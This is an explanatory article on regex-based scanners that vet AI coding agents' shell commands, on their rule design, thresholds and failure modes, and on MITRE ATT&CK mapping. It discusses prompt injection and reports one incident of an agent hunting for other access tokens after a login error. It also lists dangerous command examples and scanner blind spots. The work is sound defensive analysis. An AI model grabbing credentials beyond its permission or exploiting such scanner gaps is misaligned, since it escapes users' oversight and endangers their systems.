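# Scanning AI agents' shell commands with threat patterns mapped to MITRE ATT&amp;CK

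## What does a scanner see when an AI agent runs a command?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are software functions that search the web, edit a file or run a command in a shell. The shell is the program that runs in a terminal window, where it reads a line of text and starts the programs named in it. Developers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and test software. Much of that work goes through the shell because a shell command can do nearly anything the computer's user can do, such as install a package, search a codebase, delete a folder or send a file to another machine.

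A command scanner checks each of these commands before it runs. A pattern-based scanner compares the command's text with a list of rules, each describing how some dangerous command is written, and returns a verdict: allow the command, ask a person, or deny it. Some scanners also label their rules with IDs from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

### From a request to a running process

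Suppose a developer with a JavaScript project types "run the tests". The agent's own software, called the harness, puts those words into a longer prompt with a description of the available tools, the current folder and any earlier conversation, then sends it to the model. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that the model in OpenAI's agent returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here, it requests the shell tool with the command `npm test`, the usual way to start a JavaScript project's tests. The command has not run yet, because the model has only produced text and only the harness can act on it.

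The scanner sits in that gap. The harness passes it the call and waits for its answer before handing the command to the shell. In Claude Code, the scanner attaches through a "hook", a slot where users can plug in their own program. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* shows the message that such a program receives for this command. It contains the name of the tool (Bash, a common shell), the command text, a short description ("Run test suite"), a time limit, the current folder, and the location of the file that holds the conversation. The scanner compares `npm test` with its rules and finds no match. In Claude Code, the call then goes through the ordinary permission checks, which may still stop it.

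If the command passes, the shell processes it in the steps set out in The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the standard for Unix-like shells. The shell splits the text into words and operators, groups them into commands, expands shorthand (`~` becomes the path of the user's home folder, `*` becomes a list of file names), sets up any redirection of input and output, and only then starts a program. The operating system creates a process for that program and checks what the process tries to access against the permissions of the account that started it.

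Those permissions give limited protection. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as their user, so an agent can delete anything the developer can. When the agent runs `npm test`, `npm` looks up the definition of "test" in a project file and launches whatever it finds there as another process. The scanner read only the eight characters of the command, not that definition, and NVIDIA notes that a control that intercepts tool calls can't monitor what happens once a subprocess has started.

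The harness then appends the test results to the prompt and queries the model again. If a test failed, the model may respond with tool calls to open a file, change it and rerun the tests. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message, and the scanner has to return a verdict on every shell command among them.

### The parts of a command

`npm test` is too short to show much structure. A more typical line looks like this:

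```
grep -rn "TODO" src/ | sort > todo.txt
```

The full command finds every line that contains "TODO" in the folder `src/`, sorts the results and saves them. The command head is `grep`, the program that the command names first. The flags `-r` and `-n`, combined here, change its behavior so that it also searches subfolders and prints line numbers. `"TODO"` and `src/` are operands, the things the program acts on. (The Open Group's *Utility Conventions* (2013) calls the head the "utility name" and the flags "options".) The vertical bar is a pipe, which IBM's *Shells terminology* defines as turning the standard output of one command into the standard input of the next. Here, `sort`, the head of the second command, receives whatever `grep` found. The `>` is a redirection that sends the result to the file `todo.txt`, overwriting any existing contents.

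Neither program in this line is dangerous, and only the `>` changes the disk. If the line named the user's login script instead of `todo.txt`, the same two programs would overwrite that script. Conversely, `rm` deletes files but is routine when its operand is a temporary folder. A rule that checked only command heads would get both cases wrong, so useful rules describe combinations of a head, its flags, its operands and the operators around them.

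### Describing a form with a regular expression

Most rules express such a combination as a regular expression, or regex, a compact notation for a set of text strings. Letters stand for themselves, and a few special signs stand for kinds of characters or for repetition. Take this pattern:

```
rm\s+-rf
```

In the pattern, `\s` means any whitespace character and `+` means "one or more", so it matches `rm`, at least one whitespace character, and then `-rf`. (The `-r` flag makes `rm` delete a folder and everything in it, and `-f` skips its confirmation prompts.) The pattern matches `rm -rf /tmp/build` but not `rm file.txt`. Both examples come from Anthropic's hooks documentation, where a sample script denies any command containing `rm -rf`.

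A regex search normally succeeds if the pattern appears anywhere in the text, unless the author ties it to the beginning and end with `^` and `$`. The pattern above therefore also matches `git commit -m "drop rm -rf from cleanup"`, which deletes nothing and only stores a note about a code change. The scanner wrongly flags this command as a threat, even though the regex matched the characters correctly.

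### What reaches the scanner and what stays outside

What a scanner sees depends partly on its design. *CARE*, a research scanner for shell commands (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is fairly typical. It receives the command string, the location of the project folder, the path that the home folder's shorthand stands for, and the targets of any symbolic links (files that point to other files). It does not receive the user's request, the model's reasoning or the conversation history, and it judges each command without reference to earlier ones.

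The scanner cannot distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one, because the command string can be the same in both cases. `rm -rf build` is the right command when a developer asks for a clean rebuild, but it would destroy last week's results if the developer had just warned that `build` holds the only copy.

Claude Code's hook message doesn't include the conversation, but it gives the location of the transcript. A scanner could read that file, although Anthropic warns that it may lag behind the live session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another checker in the same product, a language model that reviews actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the output of tools. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removed the tool output because hostile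 text usually enters there.

Anthropic also tried a version that received only tool calls, much like a pattern-based scanner. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the versions compared, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Regex rules probably involve the same tradeoff, since they can't take the user's request into account either, though the test used a language model. Because regex rules check so little, they are fast, and they give the same command in the same folder the same verdict every time, regardless of what is said in the conversation.

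### Before execution, or afterwards in the logs

Security teams have long searched for dangerous commands, but mostly after the commands have run. Computers can record each program that starts, its arguments and the account that ran it. Teams collect these records in one place and run search rules over them, and a match alerts an analyst.

In Claude Code, a scanner can run from a hook that fires before a tool call and can block it, or from one that fires after the call has succeeded. Only the first can stop a command from deleting a file. A log search that finds the deletion ten minutes later can only show what the user lost.

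Searching afterwards still has advantages. The records that the operating system makes when programs start show the arguments after the shell has expanded them, with actual file names where the scanner saw only a `*`, and they cover subprocesses too. An analyst can also look at what came before and after, and can spend an hour doing so. A scanner holds up the agent while it works, so it has to return a result almost at once from one line of text. A false alarm from the scanner also stops legitimate work or interrupts a person, whereas one in a log wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time.

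Interrupting people too often can also make them less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. These figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them to support its own automatic alternative and the testers were not working on their own projects. But the decline is consistent with people approving prompts out of habit, and it means that a scanner that asks about everything provides little protection.

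### An agent's own mistakes and other people's instructions

The developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, distinguishes two reasons agents run dangerous commands. One is accident, such as when the agent deletes the wrong files or clears a production database. The other, which worries him more, is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent will read and the agent follows them. NVIDIA lists places where such instructions can be hidden in ordinary development work, including code repositories, proposed changes to a project, the history of past changes, instruction files for agents, and replies from outside tools.

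Accidents come in more than one form. Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes, as when an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy, from overeager behaviour, where it understands the goal and goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent ran into a login error in the middle of a task and began to search settings files for other access tokens it might use. Nobody had attacked it. It was trying to finish the job. (Anthropic's list also has a fourth cause, beside injection: a model that pursues a goal of its own.)

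If a planted line in a project's documentation had told the agent to look for access tokens, the agent might well have issued exactly the same search command. A rule that matches this command will catch it in both cases because the rule tests the text. The potential harm is also the same, at least up to that point. One rule can therefore serve against both accidents and attacks, and a scanner can be useful without information about causes. Anthropic reaches the same view about its own reviewer, that the defence is to block the action whatever produced it.

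An agent that runs a harmful command by mistake will usually write it in its ordinary form, since it has no reason to disguise it, but an attacker may word the command to avoid detection. The same rule will therefore probably catch a larger share of accidents than of deliberate attacks, and test results for one do not by themselves show how well the rule catches the other.

### Four measures

Measuring how well a scanner works requires a set of commands that people have already labelled dangerous or harmless. The counts in this table are invented. "Flags" means the scanner denies the command or asks about it.

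| Invented example | Scanner flags | Scanner allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless commands | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of dangerous commands that the scanner flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Anthropic reports the false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous commands that the scanner misses and would be 40% here. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that the scanner flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are dangerous, here 60 of 80, or 75%.

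F1 combines precision and detection rate in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

With the invented counts, F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a scanner cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything (perfect detection, poor precision) or by flagging only its single most certain match.

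Precision and F1 depend heavily on the mix of commands in the test. Suppose the same scanner, which flags 60% of dangerous commands and 2% of harmless ones, checks 100 dangerous commands among 100,000 harmless ones, which is probably closer to an ordinary working month. It now flags 60 dangerous commands and 2,000 harmless ones, so precision drops from 75% to about 3%, and F1 from 67% to under 6%. Liu and colleagues warn that the F1 scores from their tests with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless commands allow a fair comparison between scanners but do not estimate performance in real use.

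## How does a rule turn a command into a verdict?

The open-source agent goose has a scanner small enough to follow from beginning to end. Its developers added it in 2025, and users have to switch it on. According to goose's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the scanner compares the text of a tool call with a list of threat patterns before the call runs, gives any match a confidence score, and pauses for the user's decision if the score passes a threshold. The published code of aster, a related open-source project that uses the same patterns, shows how these steps connect.

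### What goes into a rule

A rule in this scanner has five fields. This is the one for deleting folders:

```
name:         rm_rf_root
category:     FileSystemDestruction
risk level:   Critical
description:  Recursive file deletion with rm -rf
pattern:      rm\s+(-[rf]*[rf][rf]*|--recursive|--force).*[/\\]
```

The scanner ignores case when matching a rule's pattern. When the pattern matches, the user sees the rule's description in the alert, and the risk level (Low, Medium, High or Critical) determines the score. The category places the rule in one of eight groups: file system destruction, remote code execution, data exfiltration (sending data out), system modification, network access, process manipulation, privilege escalation (gaining more rights on the machine) and command injection. The category does not affect the score, and no field holds an ATT&CK technique number.

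The list in aster has 42 rules. Only four cover destroying files or disks, while the largest group, with eleven, covers command injection. The injection rules mostly describe suspicious ways of writing a command, such as passing encoded text straight into a shell, regardless of what the decoded text would do.

### From a risk level to a question

Each risk level stands for a fixed number. Two versions of the conversion are in circulation:

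| Risk level | Score in one version of goose's rules | Score in aster |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| High | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Low | 0.55 | 0.45 |

When a score is above the threshold, aster's code asks the user what to do. Otherwise, it only writes a log entry, and the command runs. The default threshold in goose is 0.8, so both High and Critical matches stop the agent with the left column's scores, but only Critical matches do with the right column's. goose (2026) raised the documented default from 0.7 to 0.8 in January. That change doesn't affect pattern matches scored with the left column, but with the right column, every High match is now only logged instead of prompting the user. This includes matches to the rule for sending someone's SSH keys (files used to log in to other machines) to a web address.

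The documentation also seems to have the direction of the setting backwards. Its table labels thresholds below 0.50 "Very lenient" and recommends 0.90 to 1.00 for high-security environments. But according to the same page, threats that exceed the threshold need a decision, which would mean that a higher threshold leads to fewer questions for the user. At 0.96, no pattern rule could trigger a question, because no rule scores above 0.95. If goose's code makes the comparison the way aster's does, a user who follows the table to protect a sensitive machine will silence pattern alerts.

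I would not read much into the word "confidence" either.

The alert shows "Confidence: 95%", but 0.95 is a constant attached to the Critical level. It represents how bad the outcome would be if the match were right, though a user will probably read it as the chance that the match is right. It is not based on the rule's precision, which is the share of its matches that turn out to be dangerous.

The alert shows the score, the rule's description and a finding ID, with two buttons, Allow Once and Deny. The check also covers calls that the ordinary permission settings would have allowed. An early proposal for goose moved flagged calls from the approved group to the group that needs approval. A pattern match in this design therefore never blocks a command by itself. Koelemeijer (2025), a developer on the project, had the log record each allow or deny next to its finding ID. Those records could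 show which rules users keep overruling, though users who approve out of habit will make a good rule look bad.

*Add ML-based prompt injection detection* (Koelemeijer, 2025) later proposed a second check by a BERT model, a small language model that sorts text into classes. The scanner took the higher of the two scores, so the model could add alerts but couldn't remove a false one. If a pattern scored a harmless command at 0.95, a lower score from the model made no difference. By February 2026, the patterns were a fallback for when the command classifier was missing or failed, and Koelemeijer's *Fix* (2026) made the logs show when that happened.

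### `node_modules` and `cabinet`

Two of the rules cover recursive deletion. The pattern of `rm_rf_root`, shown above, needs `rm`, whitespace, a flag made of the letters r and f (or one of the long forms `--recursive` and `--force`), then `.*`, which stands for any run of characters, and finally a slash or backslash. The second rule, `rm_rf_system`, is the same up to and including `.*`, but in place of the slash it ends with a list of names, of which any one will do:

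```
(bin|etc|usr|var|sys|proc|dev|boot|lib|opt|srv|tmp)
```

These are the names of standard system folders on Linux, such as `/bin` and `/etc`. Applied to six ordinary commands, the two patterns give these results:

| Command | `rm_rf_root` | `rm_rf_system` |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf node_modules` | no match | no match |
| `rm -rf node_modules/` | match on `/` | no match |
| `rm -rf cabinet` | no match | match on `bin` |
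| `rm -rf node_modules && npm run dev` | no match | match on `dev` |
| `rm -f src/old.js` | match on `/` | no match |
| `docker build --rm -f docker/Dockerfile .` | match on `/` | no match |

The folder `node_modules` holds a JavaScript project's downloaded packages, and developers routinely delete it to reinstall them. The first two commands do the same thing to an ordinary folder, but the first gets no match and the second is rated Critical because of its trailing slash. Judging by its name, the rule was meant for the root folder `/`, but its pattern accepts a slash anywhere. In the third command, the folder `cabinet` counts as a system directory because its name contains "bin".

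In the fourth example, `.*` extends past the `&&` between two commands, so the pattern matches "dev" in the second, which only starts the project's development server. The fifth deletes a single file, but the alert would label it recursive deletion because the pattern accepts `-f` without `-r`. The last doesn't delete any of the user's files. Its `--rm` option makes Docker, a program that packages software into isolated containers, clean up after the build, and `-f` specifies the file with the build instructions.

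The verdict depends on the rule's severity as well as the match. aster rates `rm_rf_root` only High, so with its scores and a threshold of 0.8, the command with the trailing slash would run and be logged, but `rm -rf cabinet` would still stop the agent.

Both errors in the example come from a pattern that doesn't tie the name to its place in a path. A repaired version can require that the path begin with a slash directly after the flags and that a system folder's name end where the pattern expects it to:

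```
rm(\s+(-[rf]+|--recursive|--force))+\s+/(bin|etc|usr|var|sys|proc|dev|boot|lib|opt|srv|tmp)?(/|\*|\s|$)
```

The `?` makes the folder name optional, so the pattern also covers the root folder. Another slash, an asterisk, whitespace or the end of the text must follow the name (or the bare slash). The new pattern matches `rm -rf /` and `rm -rf /etc`, but none of the six commands in the table.

The repaired pattern misses some dangerous commands that the loose patterns caught by accident. `rm -rf ~/Documents` used to match because it contains a slash. It no longer does, although a developer would probably rather lose `/opt` than years of documents. `cd / && rm -rf etc` deletes the same folder as `rm -rf /etc`, but it is missed because the path after `rm -rf` doesn't start with a slash. `rm -rf build /etc` is missed because the system folder comes second. Replacing `\s+/` with `.*\s/` allows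 other text before the path and catches this last command, but it also flags `rm -rf build && ls /etc`, which deletes a build folder and only lists `/etc`. A scanner could distinguish these two cases if it first split the line into separate commands, but that takes more than a regex.

According to its documentation, the commercial scanner grith refuses outright a narrower set of deletions that no supervised agent should need: those of the root folder, named system folders such as `/etc` and `/boot`, and the data folders of databases such as PostgreSQL. A verdict of deny suits narrow targets because a wrong refusal stops legitimate work and the user can't approve the command. A broader rule does less damage if it only asks the user for approval.

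### Forbidden strings and permitted commands

A scanner can also match literal strings instead of regexes. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, has a list called *DANGEROUS_SHELL_PATTERNS* of strings that a command must not contain. The list includes `$(` and the backtick, which make the shell run a second command inside the first; `>>`, which appends output to a file; and the newline, which can start another command.

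None of these strings is harmful in itself. LangChain forbids them even when the base command is on its allow list of permitted commands, because checking the base command alone would approve `echo $(...)` regardless of what is inside the parentheses. The method is quick and easy to audit, but it doesn't account for quotation marks. Programmers often search for `<<<<<<<`, the marker that the version-control program Git leaves where two people's changes conflict, and `grep "<<<<<<<" src/app.js` would fail the check because the search text contains `<<`.

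goose's rules form a deny list: whatever matches no rule runs. An allow list reverses the default, and whatever nobody has approved in advance needs a decision. The *Bash Patterns Reference*, which documents a classifier for shell commands, combines the two. It has more than 60 safe patterns, for commands that read files, search them or show a project's history, and those run without approval. It has more than 40 dangerous patterns, which it blocks in every mode. Everything else falls into a group called `needs_review`. In supervised mode a person decides about this group, in autonomous mode the commands run, and in dry-run mode the classifier blocks them.

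The mode setting therefore determines whether the scanner is closer to an allow list or a deny list. `npm test` matches neither list, so depending on the mode, it prompts a question, runs freely or fails. Unknown commands run freely in the autonomous mode, where nobody is watching.

A deny list lets through any dangerous command its author didn't think of, and the user learns of the gap only after the damage. An allow list interrupts the user for harmless commands it doesn't include, so the user notices its gaps within minutes and can correct them more easily. But an incomplete allow list asks for approval constantly, and users who approve nearly every prompt may not read the one for a dangerous command. Anthropic lets users add safe commands they use often to an allow list to reduce this prompt fatigue.

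An allow-list entry needs as much care as a deny rule. The reference permits `sed`, a command-line text editor, only without the flag that changes files in place. It permits `curl`, which fetches web pages, only when the command requests a page's headers. If a listed program can start other programs, the list in effect permits those too.

### Rule packs, a fast filter and a time limit

Destructive Command Guard, an open-source hook started by Jeffrey Emanuel, has far more rules than goose and a more elaborate way to avoid running most of them. It sorts the rules into more than 50 packs by kind of tool, such as Git, databases, cloud providers and payment services. The packs for files and Git are on by default. A team that uses Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can switch on a pack for it, and other teams don't get false alarms from rules for tools they never use.

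The hook processes each command in four stages. It extracts the command from the agent's message, then shortens a full program path such as `/usr/bin/git` to `git`, so that one rule covers both spellings. It then runs a plain search for keywords such as `git` and `rm`. If a command contains none of the keywords from the enabled packs, the hook skips the regexes, which the documentation says happens for more than 99% of non-destructive commands. Otherwise, the hook checks safe patterns before destructive ones and allows any command that matches neither.

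The order lets a narrow exception override a broad rule. `git checkout -b feature` creates a new branch (a separate line of work) and matches a safe pattern, while `git checkout -- file.txt` throws away unsaved changes to a file and matches a destructive one. Temporary folders get the same treatment. As a result, this hook and the two earlier scanners disagree about some very ordinary commands:

| Command | goose's rules | Destructive Command Guard | *Bash Patterns Reference* |
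|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf node_modules` | allow | deny | deny |
| `rm -rf /tmp/build` | ask | allow | deny |
| `npm test` | allow | allow | depends on the mode |

The two deny rules for `node_modules` reflect a decision to refuse forced deletion almost anywhere, not a regex mistake. The pattern in goose happens to let this case through.

Some rules in Destructive Command Guard use a regex feature called negative lookahead, which makes a match depend on what does not follow. The pattern for a forced upload to a shared Git repository is one of them:

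```
git\s+push\s+.*--force(?![-a-z])
```

The part in the last brackets means "unless a hyphen or a letter comes next", so the pattern flags `--force`, which can overwrite a colleague's work, but not `--force-with-lease`, which won't overwrite commits the user hasn't seen. Checking what comes next can be slow. About 85% of the patterns run on an engine whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the command. The others need a backtracking engine, which tries one way of matching after another, and its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

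That is one reason for a hard limit of 200 milliseconds per command. In the documentation's sample trace, checking `git reset --hard HEAD` takes about 13 microseconds, so a check should reach the limit only when something has gone wrong. goose's classifier had a default limit of five seconds per request in the code Koelemeijer submitted for review.

### When the scanner can't finish

If the 200 milliseconds run out, Destructive Command Guard logs a warning and fails open, meaning it allows the command. A scanner that fails closed would block it. The hook also fails open when it cannot parse a script embedded in the command. When such a script is too large, the hook checks only a short list of critical patterns before allowing the command.

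The documentation's reason for this is that blocking a legitimate command does more harm than missing a dangerous one. But a later section sets out a "zero false negatives" philosophy, which accepts a few extra prompts to avoid losing work. The two conflict as general principles, but they are compatible if the hook errs towards blocking once a rule has matched and towards letting the agent work when it has no result.

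Whether the hook should fail open depends mostly on whom the scanner is meant to stop. Its stated threat model is a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes. Such an agent doesn't disguise its commands, so parsing failures should be rare and mostly unrelated to whether a command is dangerous. With prompt injection, an attacker could cause those failures deliberately, which makes failing open much harder to justify. The hook has a stricter setting that blocks a command when parsing fails or times out, and its documentation recommends that setting for high-security environments.

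Failing closed also has drawbacks. In Mistral's coding agent Vibe, a user can start a task from a script, with nobody present to answer questions. Vibe then denies every tool call that needs approval. This is safe, but one harmless command that nobody listed as allowed may stop the job halfway.

Many failures happen before any command arrives. Theory Delta, a third-party guide to agent tools, reports that a corrupted permission file in goose silently allowed all tool use until version 1.26.2, which stops the program instead. In aster, the scanner silently skips any rule whose regex doesn't compile. This probably affects its `shell_metacharacters` rule, because the pattern contains an unescaped square bracket that Rust's regex library treats as the start of a second, unclosed set. Losing this rule matters little, since it is rated Low and would rarely lead to a question. But a Critical rule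 with a typo that broke its regex would also be skipped without warning. A test that loads every rule and tries it on one command it should match would catch both errors.

If the machine-learning classifier fails to start, aster takes a middle course between failing open and failing closed. It logs a warning and continues with patterns alone, so users still get some protection, but less than they asked for.

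### What the agent learns from a refusal

A denied command rarely ends the task, because the model receives the refusal and continues from there. If the message for a blocked delete command is just "denied", the agent can't tell whether the rule matched the deletion, the folder or the flag, so it may try another command with the same effect.

Destructive Command Guard returns a reason, the command, the name of the rule and, where it has one, a safer alternative. For `git reset --hard`, the reason is that the command destroys uncommitted changes, and the suggestion is to run `git stash` first, which sets those changes aside. For `git clean`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track, it suggests the `-n` flag, which lists the files without deleting them. Both suggestions let the agent continue the task at little risk.

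The hook's suggestions need testing along with its rules. For `DROP TABLE`, which removes a database table, the hook suggests `TRUNCATE` if only the data has to go. `TRUNCATE` still deletes all the data in the table, and the hook's own PostgreSQL pack blocks it, so an agent that followed the suggestion would be blocked again.

People and agents also need different messages. A person may want to know how to make an exception, but an agent could use those instructions to grant itself one. Destructive Command Guard leaves the instructions out of the message that OpenAI's Codex passes to the model, but keeps the reason and the remedy. The alert in goose goes to a person, and its sample explanation, "Recursive file deletion with rm -rf", mostly repeats the command. An alert for `rm -rf node_modules/` would be more helpful if it named the folder and mentioned whether its contents can be downloaded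 again.

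## How is MITRE ATT&amp;CK used to organise the rules?

goose sorts its rules into eight groups that its developers devised, and Destructive Command Guard sorts its packs by kind of tool. A team that runs both gets alerts in two vocabularies. MITRE ATT&CK gives scanners a vocabulary that none of their developers owns. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the catalogue free of charge and bases it on attacks that people have observed, and MITRE (2026) describes it as a common language for defenders.

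The catalogue has separate parts for phones (Mobile), industrial control systems (ICS), and office and cloud computers (Enterprise). Shell commands fall under Enterprise.

### Tactics, techniques and sub-techniques

A tactic in ATT&CK is an attacker's aim, a technique is a method of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a specific form of that method. For example, an intruder might delete a server's logs so that nobody can trace the break-in. The tactic is Defense Impairment, which covers attempts to disrupt security mechanisms. The technique is Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and the sub-technique is Clear Linux or Mac System Logs (T1685.006).

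The entry for that number, MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), explains where Linux keeps its logs (mostly under `/var/log/`) and names eight groups and malicious programs that have cleared logs. It also suggests protections, such as forwarding logs to another machine, and links to guidance on detection.

Some techniques serve several aims. Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) appears under Execution, Persistence and Privilege Escalation because a scheduled job can start a program, run it again after every reboot, or run it with another account's rights. A rule that stores only T1053 doesn't record which of these aims its author meant.

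Attaching a number to a rule takes one more field. This invented rule follows goose's layout:

```
name:         clear_system_logs
risk level:   High
description:  Deletes files under /var/log
pattern:      rm\s+-rf\s+/var/log/
technique:    T1685.006
```

The scanner doesn't use a rule's ATT&CK number for matching, but copies it into the alert along with the description. The rule's author chooses the number by reading the ATT&CK catalogue. A wrong number doesn't change what the rule matches, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

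### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The current version of ATT&CK is v20, released on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise part has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Two earlier releases made more changes that rule authors need to know about.

Version 18 of ATT&CK, from October 2025, reworked the guidance on detection. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes two new kinds of entry. Detection strategies outline how to catch a technique, and analytics give the details for a particular platform. For Data Destruction, T1485, MITRE's *Detection of Data Destruction Across Platforms via Mass Overwrite and Deletion Patterns* (2025) has six analytics. The first uses Windows records of process starts, file creation and file deletion. Another, reprinted in Glexia's *Analytic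 0413*, mentions `rm -rf` and `dd`, a program that copies raw data and can overwrite a disk.

A scanner can take program names from such guidance but not much else, because the analytics were designed for searching logs after a command has run.

Version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026, split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that the split follows the attacker's intent. Stealth covers attempts to blend in while the security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers switching the tools off, or altering and deleting logs.

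Some technique numbers also changed. MITRE's *Indicator Removal* listed log clearing as T1070.002, and MITRE's *Impair Defenses* (2023) listed disabling Linux's audit system, which logs security-related events, as T1562.012. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) now lists log clearing as T1685.006 and disabling the audit system as T1685.004.

Everything that refers to the old numbers then needs updating. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* shows users of Elastic's security software how to find and relabel the affected rules, because the rule editor no longer accepts tactics or techniques from v18 or earlier. D3FEND, MITRE's own catalogue of defences, links the old number for log clearing to operating system log files and to a defence called System File Analysis, but MITRE's *Clear Linux or Mac System Logs*, which uses the new number, has no such links yet. The reference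 site Open Security Architecture compared v20 with a mapping of US government security controls made for v16.1 and found that the mapping lacked 144 of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques, about a fifth.

A scanner should therefore store the ATT&CK version next to the technique ID. T1070.002 in an old rule still identifies a behaviour, but a search for T1685.006 won't find that rule's alerts.

Version 20 of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, an independent study guide by Rees, lists nine additions, including Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), both under Execution. This count matches MITRE's totals, which rose by five techniques and four sub-techniques between v19 and v20. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions come from material the model reads. ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems,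 already listed it as AML.T0051.001 (MITRE, *Indirect*). Neither ID is of much use in a shell rule, because the scanner receives only the command that the agent writes afterwards.

### From command families to numbers

This table matches common families of risky commands with ATT&CK entries. The tactics are those of v20.

| Command family | Example | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or overwriting files | `rm -rf` on a data folder | Impact | Data Destruction, T1485 |
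| Overwriting a disk | `dd` writing to a disk | Impact | Disk Content Wipe, T1561.001 |
| Clearing system logs | `rm -rf /var/log/*` | Defense Impairment | Clear Linux or Mac System Logs, T1685.006 |
| Stopping the audit system | `systemctl stop auditd` | Defense Impairment | Disable or Modify Linux Audit System Log, T1685.004 |
| Loosening file permissions | `chmod 777` on a system file | Defense Impairment | File and Directory Permissions Modification, T1222 |
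| Scheduling a job | `crontab` | Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation | Scheduled Task/Job, T1053 |
| Changing a login script | `echo` with `>> /etc/profile` | Persistence, Privilege Escalation | Event Triggered Execution, T1546 |
| Installing a background service | `systemctl enable` | Persistence, Privilege Escalation | Create or Modify System Process, T1543 |
| Reading stored password hashes | `cat /etc/shadow` | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping, T1003 |
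| Decoding hidden text | `base64 -d` | Stealth | Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information, T1140 |
| Running downloaded code | `curl` piped into `bash` | Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter, T1059 |
| Opening a reverse shell (a shell that someone else controls over the network) | `nc` connected to a shell | Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter, T1059 |

The last two families share the number T1059, although they look different and need separate patterns. T1059 covers the use of any command interpreter, so arguably every command an agent sends to its shell belongs there, including `npm test`. Readers learn almost nothing from the T1059 label alone, so the rule's name has to describe the specific threat.

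The numbers are more useful in other rows. Suppose a scanner prompts a developer about a command that stops the audit system, and an hour later a log search finds the same behaviour on another machine. If both alerts carry T1685.004, an analyst can find them with one query, even though different companies wrote the two rules and gave them different names. The number also leads to an entry that explains the behaviour and lists known cases, so the rule's author doesn't have to explain it.

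### Where CARE's rules come from

ATT&CK can also document why a rule exists. CARE, the research scanner introduced earlier, has 139 pattern rules. Each has an identifier, a failure family, a confidence score and either a public source or a written reason. Liu and colleagues took 92 of the rules from ATT&CK and 31 from GTFOBins. They wrote the other 16 themselves because neither catalogue had an equivalent.

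GTFOBins is a public catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that can do more than their usual job. `find`, for instance, searches for files, but one of its options runs another program on each file it finds, and that program may be a shell. GTFOBins is organised by program name rather than by attackers' goals, as ATT&CK is, which makes it especially useful for checking the entries on an allow list.

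In goose, a rule's category has no effect on the verdict, but CARE weights rules by their source. Rules from the public catalogues get a higher weight than CARE's own rules. The scanner multiplies the confidence of each matching rule by its weight and keeps the highest result. CARE combines this result with evidence from the command's structure, meaning and file paths into a total risk score, and allows the command if the total is low or denies it if the total is high.

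Commands in between normally go to a judge, a language model that decides whether they are safe. But if a rule from ATT&CK or GTFOBins matches a command with a weighted confidence of at least 0.80, CARE denies the command without sending it to the judge. A match with one of the 16 handwritten rules can't trigger this shortcut, whatever its confidence.

The preference for catalogue rules makes verdicts easier to justify to an auditor, but probably not more accurate. A citation shows that attackers use some behaviour, but the rule's regex may still flag harmless commands. When Liu and colleagues removed the ATT&CK rules in one test, CARE caught fewer dangerous commands, but its false alarms on 329 harmless ones dropped from six to one. A record of few false alarms would be a better reason to skip the second check than a rule's well-known source.

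### Finding gaps, and testing what seems covered

Once every rule has a technique number, the scanner's author can list the techniques that have no rule. The list can quickly show, for example, that a scanner has thirty patterns for deletion and none for scheduled jobs. Even if each of CARE's 92 ATT&CK rules cited a different entry, they would cover only 13% of the 706 entries in the Enterprise part. Many of the others, such as phishing, intrusions through Wi-Fi networks and acquiring servers before an attack, have little to do with a Linux shell. A coverage percentage is therefore meaningful only if the list is first trimmed to techniques that an agent's command could plausibly carry out.

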